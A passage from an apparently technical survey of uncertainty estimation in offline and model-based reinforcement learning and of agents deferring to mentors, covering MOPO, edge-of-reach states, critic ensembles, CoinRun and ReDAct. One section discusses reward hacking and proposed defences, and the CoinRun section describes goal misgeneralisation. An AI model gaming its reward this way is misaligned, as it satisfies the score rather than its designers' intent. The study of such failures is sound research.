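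2. A policy's return in the model exceeds its true return by exactly γ times the discounted sum of G along the model's rollouts. Subtracting γG from every reward in the model would therefore give the policy's true return.
3. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true values. But if every value lies between −c and c, the size of G is at most c times the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one.
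4. Suppose u is never smaller than that distance, and set λ = γc. The penalty is then at least as large as γG everywhere, so a policy's penalised return in the model cannot exceed its true return.

Training on the penalised reward therefore raises a lower bound on the policy's real performance. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as any other policy π, minus 2λ times the uncertainty π accumulates in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's performance by λ times this uncertainty, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The policy that produced the data should accumulate little uncertainty, so MOPO should do roughly as well as that policy or better.

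The guarantee is very conservative. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, then c is 100 and λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the largest possible reward, so the policy would gain little from actions the data doesn't cover.

### The u in the theorem and the u in the code

In practice, MOPO departs from the theory in both parts of the penalty, λ and u. Yu and colleagues tune λ, using values of 1 or 5 in their experiments. They train an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and they define u as the largest predicted standard deviation.

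This u can be small even when the networks disagree so much that their predictions are clearly unreliable. Suppose five networks predict that a robot's next position will be 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then u is only 0.5, although the standard deviation of the five means, which measures the networks' disagreement, is 2.8.

The theorem requires an upper bound on the model's own error, which is epistemic, whereas a predicted standard deviation is meant to measure noise in the environment, which is aleatoric. The simulated robots move without randomness, so a correct estimate of the noise would be zero everywhere. The predicted standard deviation can still be useful, because a network also learns to predict a larger spread where it fits the data badly. Yu and colleagues concede that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and justify it by its results. Later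 descriptions sometimes obscure this difference. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the u of MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which is closer to the theory than to the original code.

### Benchmark results from 2020

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve D4RL datasets, four for each of three simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged walker Walker2d. For each robot, one dataset came from a random policy, one came from a half-trained policy ("medium"), one contained all the data a policy had collected during training ("mixed"), and one combined medium data with expert data.

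The penalty raised the algorithm's average score over the twelve datasets from 23.5 to 36.7 and improved its score on eleven of them. The exception was Hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 24, compared with 56 without the penalty and 112 for plain imitation. MOPO had the best scores on all three mixed datasets but did poorly on medium data. On Walker2d's medium data, for example, it scored 18, while a model-free method scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in the medium datasets vary too little for a model to generalise well.

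Two further tasks required behaviour that the data did not contain. In one, the data showed HalfCheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the unpenalised algorithm and 1,809 for the best recorded episode under the new reward. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 and the unpenalised algorithm only 14, but a model-free method came close to MOPO's score with 2,333.

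### Do the penalties track the model's true error?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties with the error they are supposed to measure. This is possible in a simulator, where one can put the robot in any state, apply the action and compare the actual next state with the model's prediction.

MOPO's penalty is the largest predicted standard deviation, and MOReL's is the largest difference between any two networks' means. The ensemble variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, as in the law of total variance, and the ensemble standard deviation is its square root. In the example with five positions, MOReL's penalty is 8 and the ensemble standard deviation is √(0.25 + 8), or about 2.9. The last two penalties compare whole distributions. One is how much the networks differ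 in the log-likelihood they assign to a next state sampled from one of them. The other is how far a randomly chosen network's distribution lies from the combined distribution of the remaining networks.

The first test used recorded data from policies other than the one behind the model's training data. For the second, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without a penalty. They selected those whose returns in the model most exceeded their returns in the real simulator, because these policies had learned to exploit the model. They then replayed each imagined move in the simulator to find the model's true error. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error:

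| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
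| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The results for exploiting policies matter most, because a penalty has to work on the actions the policy takes. A policy trained in a model favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates, whereas the policies behind recorded data chose their actions without reference to the model. On HalfCheetah, the best penalty's correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.61 on the moves the penalty is meant to catch. On Hopper it does not fall, so the size of the problem depends on the robot. Even 0.61 may be too favourable, because the exploiting policies trained without a penalty, and a policy that trains with one gains most from errors that the penalty misses.

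MOPO's own penalty did better than its theoretical weakness suggests. It came close to the ensemble measures on HalfCheetah and trailed them by 0.04 to 0.08 on Hopper. But because the penalty is the largest of several numbers, it tends to grow as the ensemble grows, so a λ that suits five networks may not suit ten. The ensemble standard deviation changes much less with ensemble size.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties detect large model errors or only distance from the data. The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest tenth of model errors with an AUROC of 0.90, and the tenth of moves farthest from any recorded move with an AUROC of 0.79. Detecting errors better than distance helps an offline agent, because it can improve on its data only if it may leave the data where the model is still accurate. The model's errors during a rollout came in spikes from which it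 often recovered, rather than simply building up.

These findings suggested longer rollouts and heavier penalties. The researchers' own run of MOPO had an average score of 34. Using 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and an automatically adjusted λ raised the average to 49. Searching for the best settings for each dataset raised it to 65, with λ as high as 39 and rollouts of up to 47 steps. MOPO's modest scores were therefore partly due to its settings. But someone with only a fixed dataset can't easily find better settings, because comparing them normally requires running the resulting policies in the environment.

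### What happens when the model is perfect

If the penalties work by keeping a policy away from model errors, a better model should give better results, and a perfect one should make the penalties unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. With no model uncertainty, every such penalty is zero, so MOPO, MOReL and their successors all become the same algorithm. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the score of MOBILE, a strong penalised method, fell from 115 with the learned model to 8 with the perfect one.

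The cause is the short rollouts. Designers stop rollouts after a few steps so that model errors cannot accumulate, but this keeps the agent from learning what follows some of the states it reaches. For example, suppose four states, A, B, C and D, come in that order. The recorded data contain A and B, and each rollout lasts two steps. A rollout from A goes to B and then C, and a rollout from B goes to C and then D. The training data now include moves out of A, B and C, but none out of D, because every rollout that reaches D stops there.

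The target for C contains the network's estimate for D, and no update corrects that estimate. If D is worth 0 but the network values it at 10, then with γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, C gets 9, B gets 8.1 and A gets 7.3. The policy then learns to head for D even though D is worth nothing. The first rollout also ends at C, but the second continues from there, so C's value does get corrected. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state, meaning that a rollout can reach it in its last step but never earlier, whatever the policy.

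In a neural network, the error can compound. C and D share weights, so raising the estimate for C may also raise the one for D, which in turn raises the next target for C. In the researchers' experiments with a learned model and no penalty, Q-values grew past ten billion. Model errors cannot explain values that large, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step with γ = 0.99. Rewards in the learned Walker2d model averaged about 4, the same as in the real simulator.

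Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple task where the agent moves around a plane and the model is exact. With 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task, the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

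This changes the explanation of why the penalties had worked. Model uncertainty is usually higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are usually found too, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the policy away from those states. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods solved the problem by accident. The two overlap only partially. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty correlated at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the disagreement among value estimates, which marks edge-of-reach states more directly. The collapse with a perfect model is stronger evidence than these correlations, and it shows that a good benchmark score does not prove that an uncertainty metric does what its designers intended. The learned models on these benchmarks are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues accept that model errors may matter more in environments that are harder to predict.

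Their own method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), has no penalty on the model. It trains ten or more Q-networks and uses the lowest of their values for the next state in every target. At a state like D, no data hold the networks together, so they disagree and the lowest value is likely to be low. The table gives average scores over each robot's medium, mixed and medium-expert datasets:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
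|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

RAVL keeps working as the model improves, though Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for the perfect model. With learned models, it has no clear advantage in score. It averaged 77 over all twelve datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE and 70 for MOPO. MOPO's scores are higher here than in 2020, partly because they come from a newer version of the datasets. RAVL's total running time was about 70% less than MOBILE's.

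### The lowest of many Q-values

RAVL's pessimism comes from model-free methods. Standard SAC already trains two Q-networks, called critics, and uses the lower of their values in the target to counter overestimation. An and colleagues increased the number of critics to N and called the method SAC-N. Unlike the heads of Bootstrapped DQN, the critics in SAC-N all learn from the same pessimistic target. The policy also chooses its actions by the lowest of the N values.

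For recorded actions, training pulls all the critics toward the same target, so they nearly agree and the lowest value is close to the average. For an action missing from the data they can differ widely. For the five value estimates from the first section (4, 5, 5, 6 and 10), the minimum is about one standard deviation below the mean. If the critics' values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

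m − k(N) σ

where k grows with the number of critics. For 2 critics k is about 0.6, for 10 it is 1.6, for 50 it is 2.3 and for 500 it is 3.0. Choosing N therefore does the same job as choosing the weight of an uncertainty penalty, but it is an expensive way to do it. Going from 10 critics to 500 does not quite double the penalty.

SAC-N needed at most five critics on the datasets that contained a policy's whole training history, but 200 to 500 on Hopper's other datasets. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates change in similar ways near the data. Suppose three critics all value a recorded action at 5, and all three estimates rise by 2 for a slightly stronger push of the leg. The minimum is then 7, which includes no penalty even though the dataset doesn't contain this action. If one estimate instead rises to 7 while the others fall to 4 and 3, the minimum is 3 and the policy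 avoids the stronger push.

Their second algorithm, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), makes the critics differ in this way. At each recorded action, it calculates the direction in which each critic's value rises fastest and adds a loss term that grows when these directions are alike. The critics still agree on the recorded actions but disagree as soon as the policy moves away from them in any direction. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks. Over 18 datasets it averaged 85.2, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N and 73.7 for CQL, the previous leading method, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty.

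The extra critics run in parallel, so training time grows more slowly than the number of critics. On Hopper's medium data, 1,000 training steps took 21 seconds with plain SAC, 31 with EDAC, 38 with CQL and 44 with SAC-N, which used 500 critics. Memory use was 1.3 gigabytes for SAC, 1.8 for EDAC and 5.1 for SAC-N.

Small datasets were harder. On a task where a robot hand learns to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations, SAC-N scored 10, plain imitation 26 and EDAC 52. On most of the other hand tasks, every method scored close to zero. An and colleagues showed that the critics disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, but did not measure whether this disagreement matched the true error of the Q-values. The evidence for the metric is therefore mainly that policies that rely on it perform well.

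RAVL makes the same minimum across critics less restrictive. Without a model, the critics train only on recorded actions, so the minimum penalises any action that differs much from them. In RAVL, the critics also train on the current policy's own actions inside the model, so the minimum mainly penalises edge-of-reach states. This may be why RAVL scored higher than EDAC on HalfCheetah's medium data (79 against 66).

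### Penalties in work from 2025 and 2026

Penalties like MOPO's are still widely used. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a policy on plentiful data from one environment and a little from another with different dynamics. They subtract a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward and describe this as the standard approach. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to games with several players, using the largest difference between two models' predictions as the uncertainty.

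Other recent work keeps the uncertainty estimate but changes how the agent uses it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a penalty with MOReL's approach of ending a rollout when it enters an unreliable region. According to *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fixed penalty needs careful tuning and may hold the agent back if it can later explore. Its method still measures uncertainty with MOPO's largest standard deviation, but treats high return and low uncertainty as separate goals and produces a range of policies from cautious to bold. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that a penalty's quality depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate, and instead builds uncertainty about the environment's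 dynamics into the training objective.

The most direct challenge to penalizing uncertainty is *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025). It illustrates the drawback of pessimism with a two-armed bandit whose data cover only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the other arm, so an agent with a strong enough penalty always pulls the known arm, even if the other is much better. The paper's own agent has no penalty and remembers what has happened since it was deployed. It tries the unknown arm for a while, then settles on whichever arm gives more reward. It loses a little reward when the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot when it is better. This approach assumes that a few bad tries do no serious harm, which isn't true in every setting where people use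 offline learning.

Without a penalty, the agent needs another protection against inflated values. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts in their method, NEUBAY. In the target for a rollout's first state, the unreliable value estimate at the end of the rollout is multiplied by γⁿ, where n is the number of steps. For γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. NEUBAY uses the ensemble's disagreement to decide where to stop each rollout, but not to change the reward. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps worked, while short ones failed because of severe overestimation, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms and set new best scores on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

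### Discounting uncertain rewards

Pessimism has also become a proposed defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The evidence is mixed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can make reward hacking worse when a reasoning language model later continues to learn online. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes to score each action by

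μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average Q-value of five networks, σₘ is their disagreement and σₕ is the disagreement among human annotators about the reward. With the paper's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, a trap with a μ of 4, a σₕ of 1 and no disagreement among the networks scores only 2. The method assumes that the error in the reward has a limit that rises with the uncertainty. In a grid with three traps, it cut visits to them by 93.6% compared with DQN. However, the annotators were simulated, and Singha made one of them much noisier at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 elsewhere), so the experiment built in the assumption it needed to test. An ablation gives some independent support: with the networks' disagreement alone, the agent made 4 trap visits, compared with 16 for ordinary Q-learning and about 0 for the full method. The formula also has the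 wrong effect on negative values, since it turns an uncertain −4 into −2 and makes a bad action look better. And if a flawed reward misleads every annotator and every network in the same way, there is no disagreement, and the trap keeps its full score of 4.

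## Asking for help when uncertain: CoinRun

An offline agent that penalises uncertainty can only avoid what it does not know. If a human, an expert policy or a stronger model is available, the agent can instead defer, which means handing over the decision. Deferral works best if the agent becomes uncertain when help would change the outcome. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested deferral in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps toward a coin. Help improved the results, but an agent that asked when its action probabilities looked uncertain did worse than one that asked at random times.

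### The deferral rule

An agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Suppose a delivery robot loses 10 points for a wrong turn and 1 point for each call to a remote operator, who goes wrong 5% of the time. At a junction where the robot goes wrong 30% of the time, acting alone has an expected loss of 3 points and asking has an expected loss of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the robot should ask. At a junction where the robot goes wrong only 12% of the time, acting alone has an expected loss of 1.2, so it should decide alone.

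If the penalty for a mistake, the operator's error rate and the penalty for a call never change, the rule simplifies to asking for help whenever the chance of a mistake is above 15%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces such thresholds to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Chow's rule is optimal for a single decision if the risk estimate is calibrated.

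Over many steps, the agent has to compare what would happen to the whole task with and without help:

A(h) = E[U | ask, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is everything that has happened so far and U is the utility of the whole task. The agent should ask when A(h), the intervention advantage, exceeds the utility lost by asking. Two decisions with the same risk can have very different advantages. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 20% in both cases, and that opening the wrong file lowers utility by 0.1 while emailing the wrong person lowers it by 10. If the helper makes no mistakes, the advantages equal the expected losses, which are 0.02 and 2. If asking lowers utility by 0.5, the agent should ask only about the email. No threshold on risk can separate the two decisions, because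 their risk is the same. A threshold of 15% would make the agent ask both times, and a threshold of 25% neither time.

An agent's risk of failure can also be highest when it is too late for help. For example, a robot that has dropped its parcel into a canal is certain to fail, and calling the operator won't change that.

An agent also cannot find the risk for a whole task by multiplying its confidence at each step, because the steps may not be independent. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent is 50% confident at each of two steps and succeeds at each half the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of completing both steps. But the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if the second succeeds only when the first fails. A fixed threshold approximates the deferral rule reasonably well only when mistakes are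 about equally harmful and help still arrives in time.

### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal.

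An agent with this guarantee can never stop trying everything. Whatever it has seen so far, the guarantee also covers some possible environment in which a course of action it has neglected leads to more reward. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

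The theorem applies only to agents with this very strong guarantee. A DQN agent has no such guarantee, so it may survive, but it may also never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee, that in the long run the agent should do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor. It hands over control for stretches of varying length, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the stretch. This probability falls to zero as the agent learns. In a small environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and agents with the stronger guarantee.

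### What asking for help can guarantee

Mentee keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, which is hard to compute when the environment is complex. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no such distribution. In each round, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

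The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in any other.

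For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. The agent then never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem needs two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. More exactly, if two situations are a distance d apart, using the action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The negative example breaks the second assumption because the safe action varies freely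 from section to section. When both assumptions hold, the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues give asks the mentor in a share of rounds that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, and its total extra risk compared with the mentor also approaches zero.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round it picks a policy according to these weights. If the mentor has never chosen the action that policy proposes in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random with a fixed probability, and only the answers to these random questions update the weights.

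The guarantee gets weaker as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. With one number, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 questions in a million rounds. With ten numbers, the exponent is 41/42 and the bound is about 720,000. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the bound would be close to one question per round.

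*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to full reinforcement learning, where actions change later states and the agent also has to collect reward. The algorithm's total lost reward and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. It also relies on transferring knowledge between similar states.

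### Requests triggered by value heads: RCMP

Practical systems usually replace these algorithms with a threshold on an uncertainty metric. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) introduced Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). The agent has several value heads, as in Bootstrapped DQN, but uses their disagreement to decide when to ask for advice. Its uncertainty is the variance of the heads' Q-values for each action, averaged over the actions. If a state has two actions with variances of 0.16 and 0.08, the uncertainty is 0.12, and the agent would ask for advice under the first experiment's threshold of 0.11. Such a threshold works only for one scale of reward, since multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply the variances by 100.

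The first experiment used a grid with holes. Next to a hole, any move had a 25% chance of ending in it. The adviser knew the optimal policy, and the agent could follow its advice for at most 700 steps over 1,000 training episodes. In 200 repeats, RCMP did better than an agent with no advice and one that received advice at random times. It tied with importance advising, in which the adviser steps in when its own Q-values for the best and worst actions differ greatly. RCMP used less advice than the other two advised agents because it stopped asking once its heads' estimates agreed, while the others used up their budgets. RCMP also doesn't need an adviser to watch every step.

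In the second experiment, the agent learned the Atari game Pong with a trained agent as its adviser. RCMP outperformed all three alternatives and again asked for less advice. This result is less certain than the first because the experiment had only 20 repeats and the published error bands cover only 60% confidence.

The uncertainty estimate was steadier with more heads. With two, it jumped suddenly when the agent met new situations, while with 100 it fell smoothly. Both experiments used five heads. Unlike many deferring agents, RCMP had the advantage of still learning, so each piece of advice reduced its need for more.

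### Calling a planner

In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) added a helper to a trained agent. Their system, PACT, combines a PPO policy with a small language model that plans routes. The agent plays FrozenLake, where it has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. PACT measures uncertainty by the policy network's disagreement under dropout. This averaged about 0.09 on a separate set of maps, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.1.

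The language model starts planning at the first move. The system simulates each plan and has the model revise it until it reaches the goal without hitting a hole. Meanwhile the policy keeps moving, but if its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the agent stops and waits for a plan until a time limit runs out. Once a plan is ready, the agent follows it to the end unless something unexpected happens. The table gives the average reward, with the share of moves that came from the language model in the last row:

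| Agent | 6 × 6 grid | 6 × 6, slippery | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Asking for one move at a time | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| PACT's moves from the language model | 28% | 58% | 81% |

The third row is the method from *When to ASK*, which queries the same language model for a single move whenever the policy is uncertain. It scored slightly lower than the policy alone on all three maps. The deferral rule explains why this can happen, because the language model alone reached the goal less than half the time and so usually chose worse moves than the agent. PACT made the same model useful by checking the model's plans.

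These results provide little evidence about the uncertainty metric. PACT follows a finished plan even when the policy is confident, and Gavenski and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that waits for plans at random times. The checking also relies on a hand-written model of the game's rules. On a grid this small, an ordinary search program with the same rules could find a safe route without a language model.

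### A small model that defers to a large one: ReDAct

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) did compare their method with random requests, and they also measured the cost in money. At every step, a small language model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and decides instead. The uncertainty metric that performed best was based on perplexity. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of the proposed action, where p is the probability that the small model gave each token. For an action of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the uncertainty is (0.11 + 0.92)/2, or about 0.51.

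The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice episodes, aiming for five calls to the large model per episode. They then ran 400 episodes of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with at most 50 steps each. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large one GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Success rate | Calls to large model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
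| Deferral at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | about $45 |

Deferring by perplexity matched the large model's success rate with about 15% as many calls to that model and a little over a third of the cost. But random deferral alone produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained over the small model. Better timing added the other 3.8 points, which is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the success rates.

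With the same two models on MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, deferring based on perplexity more clearly reduced the number of calls. It reached a success rate of 95% with 697 calls, compared with 93% and 892 calls for random deferral. The small model alone reached 85.5% and the large model alone 99%, so deferral did not fully match the large model's success rate here.

Piatrashyn and colleagues also checked how well uncertainty detected mistakes. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from the practice episodes as useful or not, and judged 856 to be mistakes. The AUROC for detecting these was 0.68 for perplexity and 0.71 for average token entropy, but using perplexity to decide when to ask for help led to more successful episodes. Uncertainty about the reasoning text was less informative than uncertainty about the action, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.68.

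In ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late in an episode because, according to Piatrashyn and colleagues, the small model grows more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. Late calls are more expensive because the large model has to read a longer history, so deferral by perplexity cost $2.10 more than random deferral despite making slightly fewer calls. The delay did more damage in CoinRun than in ALFWorld, where late help was still useful because an agent can often go back and search another cupboard.

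### Uncertain only after passing the coin

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent trained there learns to run right, and when the coin is somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and continues to the wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it afterwards. The agent still avoids monsters and jumps over gaps competently, so its movements show no sign of a problem until it misses the coin.

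Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with PPO on the standard levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins, using 1,000 random seeds for each test. When it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned 0. The researchers did not deduct points for requests, but they compared methods at the same rate of requests per step, so that no method could score higher just by asking more often.

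Five metrics came from the agent's action distribution: the probability of its most likely action, the probability of the action it drew, the network's raw scores (logits) for those two actions, and the policy's entropy. If the four possible actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 and the agent draws the second, the first metric is 0.7, the second is 0.2 and the entropy is 1.26 bits. To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded each metric on the training levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probabilities made the agent ask for help in about 20% of steps.

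Asking for help based on any of the five metrics improved the agent's performance, even when it asked very rarely, with no significant difference between the metrics. But the agent seldom asked when it reached the coin. It asked mostly after passing the coin, at the far right wall, where the coin had always been in training. There it was uncertain about what to do next.

The researchers next looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and measures how unusual an input is by its distance from that point. One version used the raw image, and the other used latent features, the numbers in the agent's network just before it chooses an action. The raw-image version did barely better than the action metrics, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. The latent-feature version did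 clearly better, but its requests for help had no detectable connection with the appearance of the coin.

The random baseline, which asked with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than all five action metrics and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because it spread its requests over the whole level, so some of the expert's help came before the agent could miss the coin. For example, an agent that asks in a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of getting at least one expert action in the ten steps before it reaches the coin, while an agent that asks only at the wall gets none in those steps.

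Using the metrics to decide when to ask for help worked better than getting no help, but worse than asking at random. The gain therefore came from the help itself, and without the random baseline the metrics would have looked successful.

### The coin missing from the agent's representation

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more policies with PPO on the test levels to estimate how well an agent could do by asking for help at the right moments. At every step, these policies chose only whether the original agent or the expert would act. One received the raw image and the other the original agent's latent features. Neither is a practical method, because a designer normally has no access to the test conditions in advance.

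Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. They had learned very different habits:

| Input to the policy | Requests when the coin is present | Requests when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The policy with the raw image reliably asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy with latent features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Asking near ledges works because the coin often lies on one, and the expert can choose the right jump there.

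Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's latent features do not represent the coin. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent could earn the full reward without recognising it. If so, no threshold on the agent's action probabilities or latent features can respond to the coin's new position. This would also explain why the anomaly detector did not react to the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the features might represent the coin even if the policy does not use that information. Training a simple classifier to find the coin from the latent features would test the explanation more directly.

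It also shows where the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees can fail. The algorithm Plaut and colleagues proposed in 2024 asks for help when a situation is unlike those in which the mentor has already helped. If it measured distance using this agent's features, levels with the coin ahead and levels with the coin behind could look identical, although they require different actions. Local generalisation would then fail, and the agent would not ask for help.

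The study did not test ensembles or longer handovers to the expert. All five action metrics came from a single policy network, and a spread-out action distribution is not the same as epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble might work better, although every member would have learned on levels where running right was enough. The expert took over for only one step at a time, after which the original agent could go back to running right. Longer handovers might help an agent that asks rarely but at the right moment.

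### Nineteen environments: YRC-Bench

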